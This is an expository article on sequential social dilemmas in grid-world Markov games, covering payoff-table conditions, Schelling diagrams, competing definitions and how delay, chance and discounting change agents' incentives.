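# Sequential social dilemmas: building and verifying social dilemmas in grid-world Markov games

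## Social dilemmas, Markov games and grid worlds

A social dilemma is a situation in which selfish choices benefit the individual but leave everyone worse off than mutual cooperation would. Villagers who share a fishery face one, and so do farmers who share an irrigation channel that someone has to maintain. Game theorists usually study these dilemmas with a payoff table, which lists what each player receives for every combination of choices. Since 2017, researchers who train AI agents by trial and error have also built them as grid worlds, which are simple video-game maps divided into squares where several agents move and collect rewards. A grid world is a sequential social dilemma when the payoffs for cooperating and defecting, as whole strategies rather than single moves, form a social dilemma.

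Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) built one of the best-known sequential social dilemmas in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Five agents share a map with an orchard and, some distance away, a river. An agent earns one point for each apple it eats. Waste builds up in the river, and the dirtier the river gets, the more slowly apples grow, until they stop growing. Any agent can clean the river, but cleaning earns no points, and an agent can't eat apples while it is at the river. Each agent therefore does best by staying in the orchard while others clean, but if all five stay there, the apples stop growing and there are none left to eat.

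The designer intends the game to be a social dilemma, but has only written rules about apples and waste, which assign no payoff to "cooperating". If the river lay two steps from the trees, the apples an agent ate after cleaning might make up for the reward it gave up to clean, and perfectly selfish agents would clean. If waste built up faster than five agents could clear it, cleaning would help no one. In either case the dilemma would disappear, although the map would look much the same. Saying exactly what makes the game a dilemma requires a payoff table.

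### Greed, fear and the payoff table

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. When both cooperate, each receives R, the reward. When both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, the paper that introduced the term, define a social dilemma by four conditions:

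1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an equal chance of being the exploiter or the exploited.
4. T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

A player may defect out of greed, because exploiting a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating with one, or out of fear, because cooperating with a defector yields a lower payoff than defecting too. Without the condition on 2R, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily.

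The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma. In the version in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), two suspects serve one year each if both stay silent and two years each if both testify against each other. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three years. Counting years as losses, R is −1, P is −2, S is −3 and T is 0. These payoffs satisfy all four conditions, with both greed and fear present.

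Two other games each meet the conditions with only one of the motives. In Chicken, two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues use the payoffs below.

| Game | R | P | S | T | 2R against T + S | Greed | Fear | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
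| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 > 4 | yes | yes | both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 > 5 | yes | no | one defects, one cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 > 3 | no | yes | both cooperate, or both defect |

A stable outcome here is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which neither player randomises and neither could earn more by changing only its own choice. The games differ in which choice earns more for a player who expects the other to cooperate with probability p. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1, so defecting is always one point better. In Chicken, cooperating earns 2p + 1 and defecting earns 4p, so defecting is better only when p is above one half. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating earns 4p and defecting earns 2p + 1, so cooperating is better once p passes one half.

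A designer can solve the Stag Hunt by giving each player reason to expect cooperation, but this has no effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and makes matters worse in Chicken. A payoff table with neither greed nor fear is not a social dilemma. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) classifies the four combinations of greed and fear this way, with "no dilemma" as the fourth.

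### Public goods and commons

Hughes and colleagues, following an earlier classification, distinguish two kinds of social dilemma with more than two players. In a public goods dilemma, individuals must give something up to provide a resource that all share, as with the river. In a commons dilemma, individuals gain by using up a shared resource. Harvest, the companion game in the same paper, is a commons dilemma because apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so an agent that strips a patch gains apples now but leaves the group with a patch that won't regrow.

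*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) describes providing a public good as asymmetric, because the cleaners make the sacrifice and everybody benefits, and restraint in a commons as symmetric, because every agent faces the same temptation. One might therefore expect a single cooperator to achieve more at the river than in the orchard. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues found this in October 2026 when they put five different language models together in versions of the two games with hidden rules that the models had to discover. One cooperative agent kept the public good going, which lowered its own score, but it could not stop the others from exhausting the orchard. The experiment covered only three random configurations of each game, so it illustrates the contrast but does not measure it precisely.

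### A corridor with a river and a tree

A Markov game is a model in which several agents act step by step in a shared, changing state, each with its own reward. A corridor of five squares is enough to illustrate every part of this definition. It has a river at square 1, a single apple tree at square 5, and two agents, A and B, that walk between them.

The *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next, which here means the positions of A and B, whether the river is clean or dirty, and whether there is an apple on the tree. If the agents may share a square, there are 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 100 states. On each step, both agents simultaneously choose an *action*: move left, move right, stay put or clean. A *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and actions, not on earlier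 ones. In this example, cleaning at square 1 makes the river clean, and a clean river turns dirty again with probability one in ten on each step. An empty tree bears an apple with probability one half if the river is clean and never if it is dirty. The *reward* is 1 for an agent that picks an apple at square 5 and 0 for everything else, including cleaning.

Partial observation means that an agent does not see the whole state. An *observation function* determines what each agent sees, which in the corridor might be its own square and the squares next to it. An agent under the tree then sees only squares 4 and 5, so when apples stop appearing, it cannot tell whether the river is dirty or it has just been unlucky. Agents in actual grid worlds see more squares, but still not the whole state. Those of Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues saw 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side, and those of Hughes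 and colleagues saw a window of 15 by 15.

A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes, possibly with some randomness. "Walk to square 5 and stay there" is a policy, and so is "walk to square 1 and clean on every step". More elaborate policies also use a memory of earlier observations.

An agent's *return* is the sum of its rewards over an episode. A discounted return gives later rewards less weight, by multiplying the reward at step t by γ to the power t, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1:

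r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Because both the world and the policies involve chance, the payoff is the average of this sum over many episodes. If γ is 0.9, A waits under the tree and B cleans the river at step 0, then A can eat an apple as early as step 1, with a weight of 0.9. B has to walk four squares, so it can eat its first apple at step 4 at the earliest, with a weight of about 0.66, if A has left one. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in episodes of 1,000 steps. With that factor, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37 per cent of its full value, and at the start of an episode, a reward at the end is worth almost nothing.

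A payoff table is a Markov game with one state, which both players can see, and two actions. The corridor's rules don't specify R, P, S and T, so we have to choose policies to represent cooperation and defection, then find out what they earn against each other. Suppose defectors stay under the tree and cooperators clean on every step, starting with a dirty river and an empty tree. Two defectors earn nothing because no apples ever grow, so P is 0. A lone cleaner never leaves the river, so S is 0, while the defector eats every apple. Two cleaners never eat either, so R is also 0. The condition R > P therefore fails, and there is no dilemma with these policies. If the cooperators took turns at the river, both would eat and R would be positive, so the same corridor could then be a social dilemma.

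### How the agents learn

Nobody can work out good policies by hand in a world much larger than the corridor, so researchers train them, usually with independent reinforcement learning. In the experiments of Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the discounted return to expect from each action, given the current observation. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes acts at random to explore; the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% during training. The agent stores each observation, the action it took, the reward it received and the next observation. It uses these records to repeatedly move its estimate for the action taken towards the reward plus γ times its highest estimate for the next observation. Each agent learns from its own observations and rewards. The algorithm has no model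 of the other agents, so their behaviour affects the learner only as part of its environment.

Later work has changed the algorithm more than the idea. Hughes and colleagues used a method that adjusts the policy directly as well as estimating returns. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine such environments, uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method of the same family, and can let all agents share one network to speed up training. Each agent can still learn from its own reward alone, and this setting makes it selfish.

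The method's weakness is that each player's environment keeps changing. B learns while A does, so what worked for A earlier in training may fail later, and the convergence guarantees for a single learner in a fixed environment no longer apply. There is little theory to replace them. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) cites a proof that, in games of fixed length with no restriction on how the players' rewards relate, learning independently with a guarantee of no regret in hindsight is PPAD-hard. This means that no efficient algorithm is known, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

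Training can also lead to opposite outcomes under the same payoffs. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. Agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection. Agents that spent half their episodes against a varied pool of fixed strategies, without being told which opponent they faced, learned to cooperate. Whether agents learn to defect or cooperate is therefore only weak evidence of whether a new grid world contains a dilemma.

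### What payoff tables leave out

Given these complications, a designer might reasonably prefer to stay with the table. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues name five features of real social dilemmas that it ignores:

1. Real dilemmas extend over time. Keeping a river clean takes many trips.
2. "Cooperate" and "defect" are labels for policies, not for elementary actions. A step to the left in the corridor is neither one nor the other.
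3. Cooperativeness may be a matter of degree, since an agent can clean often, now and then, or hardly ever.
4. Decisions are only roughly simultaneous. A can watch B set off towards the river and then decide to stay where it is.
5. Players have only partial information about the world and about what the others are doing.

Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, grant that repeated play, continuous actions and game trees can capture some of this, but they still regard the Markov game as the natural choice. Their most important consideration is that an agent has to learn how to carry out its choice, which no payoff table can express. Cooperating and defecting are equally easy in a table. In the corridor, an agent under the tree can free-ride by standing still, while a cleaner has to learn to walk four squares, take an action that earns no immediate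 reward, and connect that action to apples that grow at the far end, out of its sight.

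## When a Markov game counts as a social dilemma

R, P, S and T are undefined for the corridor until someone decides which policies count as cooperating and which as defecting. Leibo and colleagues include that choice in their definition. For two players, a sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game, a set of cooperating policies and a set of defecting policies, with no policy in both sets.

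To sort policies into a cooperating set and a defecting set, a designer measures some behaviour and picks two thresholds. If the behaviour is aggression, policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating and policies above the upper one count as defecting. Policies in between belong to neither set. The designer then takes a policy from each set, starts the game in some state s, and computes each player's expected discounted return for every pairing of the two policies. These returns are R(s), P(s), S(s) and T(s), where the letters mean the same as in a one-shot payoff table.

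The game is a sequential social dilemma if, for some states s, these four numbers satisfy the four conditions on a payoff table. Leibo and colleagues call the table of these numbers an empirical payoff matrix because in practice it comes from playing sampled policies against each other.

Whether a Markov game counts as a social dilemma depends on the setting of its rules. When Leibo and colleagues varied quantities in their two games, such as how long apples take to regrow, some settings gave payoff tables that violated R > P or showed neither greed nor fear.

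### How much the labels and the starting state decide

The infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much the classification depends on the policies. In this example, the payoffs for each round are R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, and the discount factor is 0.9, so one point in every round is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The state is the pair of moves from the previous round. The defecting policy always defects. The cooperating policy could either always cooperate or play tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

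| Cooperating policy | Moves in the round before | R | P | S | T | Resulting table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | any | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Tit-for-tat | both cooperated | 30 | 10 | 9 | 13 | Stag Hunt |
| Tit-for-tat | both defected | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | no dilemma |

All three rows use the same rules. A defector who meets tit-for-tat after a round of cooperation earns 4 once and then 1 per round, for a total of 4 + 9 = 13. It would get 30 by cooperating, so only fear remains as a reason to defect. After a round of mutual defection, two tit-for-tat players copy each other's defection forever, so "cooperating" achieves nothing.

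The definition requires only one state that meets the conditions, so the repeated game with tit-for-tat still counts as a dilemma. A huge map would also count if the conditions held only in one remote position that agents rarely reach. A designer who wants the conflict to affect play should therefore compute the table from the states in which episodes begin.

The definition also leaves open whether the conditions must hold for every pair of policies from the two sets. Leibo and colleagues averaged over sampled pairs, and an average can meet the greed condition when many of the pairs do not. Even if the conditions hold for every pair, they compare only the policies in those sets. A policy outside both sets, such as cleaning only when the river is nearly full of waste, might earn more.

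Later papers keep the clause about states but change other parts of the definition. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) gives each agent its own R, P, S and T, for games where the players are in different positions, and requires both agents to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), Wang, Hao and colleagues require both greed and fear, which excludes Chicken and the Stag Hunt. They also replace the two sets of policies with a ranking, made by blending a trained cooperating policy with a trained defecting one. The weights only give an order, so a blend with weight 0.6 on the cooperator counts as more cooperative than one with weight 0.3, but not as twice as cooperative. This avoids thresholds, but researchers still have to choose which two policies to put in the payoff table.

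Another option is to use the payoffs to decide which actions count as cooperation. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) treats an action as cooperative when it benefits the other player. In its model of debate, compromising is the cooperative action when truth carries very little weight. When truth carries more weight, a bolder strategy is cooperative and compromising is defection. A designer who always labeled compromising as cooperation would misclassify the second case.

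### Two curves for a larger group

A payoff table grows quickly with the number of players. If five players each choose between two policies, there are 32 combinations, each with five payoffs. Hughes and colleagues therefore based their definition for N players on a Schelling diagram, which needs only ten numbers for five players.

Let R_c(ℓ) and R_d(ℓ) be the average returns of the cooperators and the defectors in a group that contains ℓ cooperators. The diagram plots R_c(ℓ + 1) and R_d(ℓ) against ℓ, which now counts only the *other* players who cooperate. If an agent cooperates, the group has ℓ + 1 cooperators, and if it defects, the group has ℓ. The two curves therefore show, at each ℓ, the agent's payoff from cooperating and from defecting.

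Hughes and colleagues then state that a Markov game with its two policy sets is a sequential social dilemma if and only if:

1. R_c(N) > R_d(0), so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R_c(N) > R_c(0), so mutual cooperation beats being exploited by defectors.
3. R_d(i) > R_c(i) for sufficiently small i (fear), for sufficiently large i (greed), or both.

### A slip in the index

R_c(0) is undefined because it would be the average return of the cooperators in a group that has none. The correct term is R_c(1), the return of a lone cooperator.

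A more serious fault of the comparison is that R_d(i) and R_c(i) come from the same group. Comparing them shows whether the group's defectors earn more than its cooperators, but not what a cooperator would earn by defecting, because that switch would leave the group with one fewer cooperator.

With two players, R_c(2) is R, R_c(1) is S, R_d(1) is T and R_d(0) is P. Both returns exist only at i = 1, so the fear and greed conditions both become T > S. The Stag Hunt, with R = 4, T = 3 and S = 0, therefore meets the greed condition, even though exploiting a cooperator earns less than cooperating with one. The wording also admits games with no dilemma. If R = 4, T = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, yet T > S holds, and so do the other conditions once R_c(1) replaces R_c(0).

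Comparing the two curves at the same point on the axis repairs the definition:

- Fear: R_d(ℓ) > R_c(ℓ + 1) for small ℓ, starting at ℓ = 0.
- Greed: R_d(ℓ) > R_c(ℓ + 1) for large ℓ, up to ℓ = N − 1.

For two players these become P > S and T > R, as they should.

The difference matters for public goods. A lone cleaner may earn less than the free-riders around it but more than it would if nobody cleaned. In that case, only the printed comparison indicates fear. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues repeat the printed wording in their main text but compare the right quantities in an appendix. They find greed but not fear in their cleaning game. Apples grow only if someone cleans, so a lone cooperator earns more than a player does when everyone defects. In their harvesting game, a player earns more by defecting however many co-players cooperate, so both greed and fear are present.

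Hughes and colleagues evidently meant the repaired version. Their supplement correctly attributes defection to fear in the Stag Hunt and to greed in Chicken, and its formulas work if the index counts only the other cooperators. *Predicting human cooperation* (2024) uses that count, so its exploitation condition is R_c(N − 1) > R_c(0), whereas *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) copies the original R_c(N) > R_c(0). The slip would affect an automatic check built from the printed conditions, but not a Schelling diagram that plots the correct curves.

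Even the repaired conditions examine only the two ends of the diagram. Consider three players with these returns:

| Other cooperators | Return from cooperating | Return from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |

The diagram shows no fear at its left end or greed at its right end. But when only one player cooperates, no player gains by switching alone, because the cooperator would drop from 2 to 0 by defecting and each defector would drop from 5 to 4 by cooperating. The group then earns 12 in total when it could earn 24. A designer should therefore check the middle of the diagram as well as its ends.

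### When the best group divides its labour

The version for N players has no counterpart to the two-player condition 2R > T + S. One could be written as

N × R_c(N) > ℓ × R_c(ℓ) + (N − ℓ) × R_d(ℓ), for every ℓ from 1 to N − 1,

which means that a group of cooperators earns more in total than any mixed group. Hughes and colleagues describe their definition as consistent with the earlier one, but without this condition it is wider, even for two players. A game with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 7 passes the N-player test and fails the two-player test, because two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 (before discounting) instead of 3.

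In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) object to this gap and illustrate it with a three-player game called Too Many Cooks in Prison. They compare cooperation to paying taxes in a country whose government wastes the money once it has too much.

| Cooperators | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
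| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | – | 6 |

A player gets 4 for exploiting two cooperators and 2 for cooperating with them, so Hughes and colleagues' conditions hold. But the group does best with one defector. Willis and colleagues regard this as a social dilemma combined with a coordination problem, because the players must also decide who gets to defect.

The river in Cleanup can create the same structure. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, two of the five agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste in the groups that earned a large collective return. If a "cooperator" is an agent that cleans all the time, a group of five cooperators eats nothing, as in the corridor, and agents that stay in the orchard count as defectors even when the group needs them there. Under this definition, Cleanup would not count as a social dilemma if full cooperation had to be best, and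 dropping that requirement would still leave useful agents labeled as defectors. Classifying policies by their contribution over a whole episode works better, because agents that take turns cleaning the river then count as cooperators.

### Intertemporal dilemmas

Hughes and colleagues call a sequential social dilemma *intertemporal* if defecting is the best choice in the short run. More exactly, given a starting state and any policies for the other players, the policy with the highest return over the next k steps must be a defecting one for every sufficiently small k. In the cleaning game, players get reward from the orchard immediately but benefit from a clean river only later.

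Their supplement approximates the short-run Schelling diagram of such a game with two flat lines, the defectors' line above the cooperators'. Over a few steps, the other players' behaviour hardly affects the supply of apples, so a player earns more by defecting, however many others cooperate. A cleaning game with no fear over a whole episode can therefore still discourage a lone cleaner whose learning algorithm responds mostly to the next few rewards.

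Taken literally, the condition can fail for trivial reasons. An agent at the river end of the corridor needs four moves to reach the tree, so over three steps every policy earns nothing and no policy is better than another. The condition is informative only from states where some reward is within reach.

Many sequential social dilemmas are intertemporal, but Leibo and colleagues' definition does not require this. In their Gathering game, an agent defects by firing a beam that temporarily removes its rival, and it benefits only later, when it has the apples to itself. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes all sequential social dilemmas as games in which selfish actions bring immediate benefits and affect the group over a longer period. That description fits games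 about a shared river or orchard better than it fits Gathering.

### Rival criteria

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, start from the idea that cooperation should help the group. They also divide policies into two sets, but require that:

- the sum of all returns is higher when an agent cooperates than when it defects, whatever the others do;
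- each agent would earn more by defecting against at least one combination of the others' policies;
- every agent earns more under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection.

In their earlier work on payoff tables, Willis and colleagues call a dilemma *strict* if defecting gives a player a higher payoff than cooperating against every combination of the others' actions, and *partial* if it does so against at least some. The Prisoner's Dilemma is strict, while Chicken and the Stag Hunt are partial. The criterion for Markov games requires only a partial dilemma. It also counts the three-player trap in the middle of the diagram as a dilemma, where the group's total rises from 0 to 12, 14 and then 24 as each player switches to cooperating.

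For two players, Willis and colleagues' requirement on the group's total becomes 2R > T + S > 2P. The second inequality rules out some ordinary Stag Hunts that satisfy the conditions of Leibo and colleagues. If a hare is worth 3 whether or not the other hunter also chases hares, and half a stag is worth 4, then R = 4, P = T = 3 and S = 0. When both hunters are chasing hares and one switches to the stag, that hunter catches nothing and the total falls from 6 to 3. Excluding this game is a loss for a designer who wants to study trust, but not for one who wants to study sacrifice for the group, since the lone stag hunter's effort benefits nobody.

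The result also depends on measuring the group's welfare by the sum of returns. Willis and colleagues point out that the Prisoner's Dilemma would no longer qualify if welfare meant the payoff of the worst-off player, because cooperating with a defector would lower the smallest payoff from 1 to 0.

Another definition uses a game's equilibria and doesn't require labelling policies. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) counts a Markov game as a social dilemma whenever its *price of anarchy* is above 1. The price of anarchy is the highest total return that any joint policy achieves divided by the total return in the worst Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, it is 6 divided by 2, or 3.

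Duque and colleagues applied the criterion to InvestESG, a simulation introduced as a social dilemma in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate risk. At its default settings, the measured ratio was close to 1, so the game was not a dilemma. Even investors who cared almost exclusively about companies' environmental and social scores did not change the outcome. The game became a dilemma after Duque and colleagues made each dollar of spending 70 times as effective. They had shown in a simplified version that this effectiveness determines whether spending can benefit the companies as a group while leaving the one that pays worse off.

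The price of anarchy is hard to compute in a large grid world, where nobody can list the equilibria. If the worst equilibrium earns nothing, as when nobody cleans the river, the ratio is not finite. More importantly, the ratio can exceed 1 even when the players have no conflict of interest. In Pure Coordination, two players each earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If both choose at random, each averages one half and neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium and the ratio is 2. Willis and colleagues (2023) put the ratio at 1, which is right only if randomised equilibria do not count. Yet they discuss this randomised equilibrium earlier in the paper, as an objection to the sociologist Peter Kollock's definition of a social dilemma as any game with an equilibrium that leaves everyone worse off than they could be. Kollock's definition also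 admits Pure Coordination.

The conditions of Leibo and colleagues exclude Pure Coordination, because R equals P, but they admit a similar game. Suppose two people want to meet at one of two cafés, and each earns 2 at the better café, 1 at the worse one and 0 if they miss each other. If choosing the better café counts as cooperation, then R = 2, P = 1 and S = T = 0. This game meets all the conditions, with fear as the motive, even though the two people always earn the same amount and so have no conflict of interest.

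The table applies four criteria to these games. The N-player column uses the repaired comparison and the last column counts randomised equilibria.

| Game | R, P, S, T | Leibo and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues, repaired | Willis and colleagues, Markov version | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 1, 0, 4 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Chicken | 3, 0, 1, 4 | yes | yes | yes | 1.5 |
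| Stag Hunt | 4, 1, 0, 3 | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Stag Hunt with equal hares | 4, 3, 0, 3 | yes | yes | no | 1.33 |
| Two cafés | 2, 1, 0, 0 | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| Pure Coordination | 1, 1, 0, 0 | no | no | no | 2 |
| Taking turns pays | 3, 1, 0, 7 | no | yes | no | 3.5 |
| Too Many Cooks in Prison | three players | does not apply | yes | no | not finite |

Other definitions are broader or narrower than these. *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* (2019) counts five two-player games as social dilemmas besides the three standard ones, including further coordination games and the Prisoners' Delight, where a population of cooperators is stable. *Translucent Players* (2014) requires a single Nash equilibrium and a single best outcome for the group, where every player does better than at the equilibrium. This narrower definition excludes Chicken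 and the Stag Hunt, which have several equilibria. It suits Markov games badly because long repeated interaction tends to create many equilibria.

Much of the disagreement concerns the Stag Hunt. Duque and colleagues first give a definition that requires each player to gain by deserting a group of cooperators, which excludes the Stag Hunt. They then adopt the price of anarchy, which includes it. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, class it as a social dilemma but calculate that mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium without any altruism. A designer who wants agents to face a temptation should require greed, because with fear alone they may have nothing to overcome except doubt about each other.

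Papers also use the word "strict" in conflicting ways. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, call a game strict if some Nash equilibrium earns the group less than another *locally stable* outcome, meaning one that neither player can improve on by a small change to its own strategy. By that standard the Stag Hunt is strict, since mutual defection is an equilibrium and mutual cooperation is stable and better for the group. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not, because it has no second stable outcome. As Willis and colleagues use the word, the Prisoner's Dilemma is strict and the Stag Hunt is not.

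In Wolfe and Plotkin's own model, two foragers are on a line with a small known reward at one end and a larger undiscovered one at the other. Each forager's strategy is how often it explores, and the two split a reward when they are at it together. Almost every setting had some stable outcome that was worse for the pair than another, so a criterion that loose would hardly distinguish between games. Strict dilemmas were rarer. When the far reward is four steps away and worth 2.1 times the near one, both foragers exploring is an equilibrium that earns the pair 84 per cent of what the best stable outcome would, and 83 per cent of starting points lead to it. In the best outcome one forager stays at home and the other explores, so neither "explore" nor "stay" can serve as the cooperating policy. A definition that compares a group of cooperators with a group of defectors would therefore not cover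 this dilemma.

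## How delay, chance and partial observation disturb the incentives

The designer of a grid world sets the reward for each event and the rules for how the world changes from one step to the next, but R, P, S and T also depend on the map, the timing, the number of agents and how well the agents play. In the five-square corridor, a cleaned river stays clean for ten steps on average, so an agent that cleans once and walks back to the tree finds the river still clean about two times in three. In a corridor of 50 squares with the same rewards and rules, the river would still be clean on fewer than one trip in a hundred. The cleaner would also get much less from its work, because an agent waiting under the tree would have eaten nearly every apple that the cleaning produced.

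### Delay

Suppose two agents each have ten apples within reach and can eat one per step from step 0 to step 9. An agent cooperates by leaving its apples alone, which gives the other agent 30 apples at step 200, and defects by eating them. The upper half of the table below shows the payoffs, which form a Prisoner's Dilemma if we count apples but not if we apply a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

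| Effect of one agent's restraint | Measure | R | P | S | T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 apples for the other agent at step 200 | total | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 30 apples for the other agent at step 200 | discounted | 4.0 | 9.6 | 0 | 13.6 | no dilemma |
| 12 apples for each agent at step 50 | total | 24 | 10 | 12 | 22 | no dilemma |
| 12 apples for each agent at step 50 | discounted | 14.5 | 9.6 | 7.3 | 16.8 | Prisoner's Dilemma |

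When both agents cooperate, each gives up 10 apples and gets 30, a gain of 20. But an apple at step 200 is worth only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.134, at the start of the episode, so the 30 apples are worth 4.0 and the 10 early ones are worth 9.6. Mutual cooperation therefore leaves each agent about 5.5 worse off in discounted return, and the condition R > P fails. Someone who counts apples would say that agents who both defect are in a dilemma, although they did as well as they could by the discounted return they were trained on. Mutual cooperation would be better than mutual defection if the 30 apples came within 113 steps, or if the discount factor were above about 0.9944.

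The lower half of the table shows that delay can also create a dilemma. Here an agent that gives up ten apples brings 12 apples to each agent at step 50. Without discounting, even a selfish agent should cooperate, because it gets back more than it gave up. Discounting reduces the value of its 12 apples to 7.3, so it loses by cooperating, although both agents would still be better off if both cooperated.

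Leibo and colleagues' payoff tables use discounted returns. In *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), an earlier version of the paper that introduced the river game, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues give their agents a discounted objective but measure group performance using the undiscounted sum of rewards. A designer who uses the undiscounted sum should check that the discounted returns also form a dilemma.

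### The delayed inequity signal

Even if cooperation has the higher discounted return, an agent has to discover this. Hughes and colleagues use a learning algorithm that adds up an agent's rewards over the next few steps and relies on the agent's estimate of the rewards after that. A distant consequence therefore affects learning only through an estimate that the agent is still improving.

Hughes and colleagues tested the importance of timing with agents that dislike inequality. Besides its apples, each agent received a penalty that depended on how its recent rewards compared with those of the others. If eᵢ is a running total of agent i's rewards in which older rewards gradually fade, then in a group of N agents the penalty is

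α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) + β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other agents j. The first term penalises an agent for being behind, and the second for being ahead. The groups had five agents, and the best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

The penalty for inequality arrives long before the damage that selfish behaviour does. In the river game, an agent that eats while others clean gets ahead and incurs the penalty at once. It can reduce the penalty by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the others to eat. In the orchard game, an agent that falls behind while another strips a patch has an immediate reason to fine that agent with a beam.

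The researchers then delivered the same penalty later. In the river game, the penalty for being ahead no longer improved the group's return when it was delayed. In the orchard game, effective policing required the penalty for being behind to arrive during the overharvesting. Apart from discounting, a delay hardly changes the total reward for a given course of behaviour over an episode, so the result suggests that learning depended on when the penalty arrived as well as on its size. The text doesn't state how long the delays were, so a designer can't use the experiment to determine how much delay is too much.

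### Chance

In Hughes and colleagues' orchard, an empty square regrows its apple with probability 0.005 per step if one other apple is nearby and 0.02 if two are, so the average waits are 200 and 50 steps. If nothing else nearby changes, a square with one apple nearby will still regrow before a square with two about one time in five. An agent that compares one greedy harvest with one restrained harvest would therefore draw the wrong conclusion equally often. It can correct this by averaging over many harvests, but the other agents are changing their behaviour in the meantime.

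Chance also makes it harder for the designer to measure the payoffs. Suppose an agent's return has a standard deviation of 20 apples from one episode to the next, and T is really 2 apples higher than R. An average over n episodes has a standard error of 20/√n. With 100 episodes for each payoff, the standard error of the difference T − R is about 2.8 apples, which is more than the difference itself, so the measured payoffs could easily show no greed. Reducing that standard error to 1 apple takes 800 episodes for each payoff. Running more episodes with the same trained agents also doesn't measure how much the payoffs would differ if the agents were trained again.

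Randomness in the rules can change average payoffs as well as their spread. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* compares a normal two-player version of the river game with one in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. An agent counted as a cleaner if it used the cleaning action at least 50 times per episode. Selfish agents ended with one cleaner and one free-rider in all ten training runs of each version. When agents were trained to value both the other's reward and equality, both became cleaners in six of ten runs of the normal version and nine of ten runs with the unreliable beam.

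A beam that fails half the time cleans half as much per attempt on average, which makes a second cleaner more useful. Agents also need about twice as many attempts to clean the same amount of waste, which pushes more of them past the threshold of 50. Both effects come from the lower average cleaning rate, so they don't show that chance itself encourages cooperation. To isolate the effect of chance, a designer could make the beam fail half the time but remove twice as much waste when it works.

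### Conditional cooperation

The payoff tables for delay compared only agents that always cooperate with agents that always defect. A long episode also gives an agent time to cooperate conditionally, for as long as the other agent does. Tit-for-tat does this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where it turned the payoff table into a Stag Hunt.

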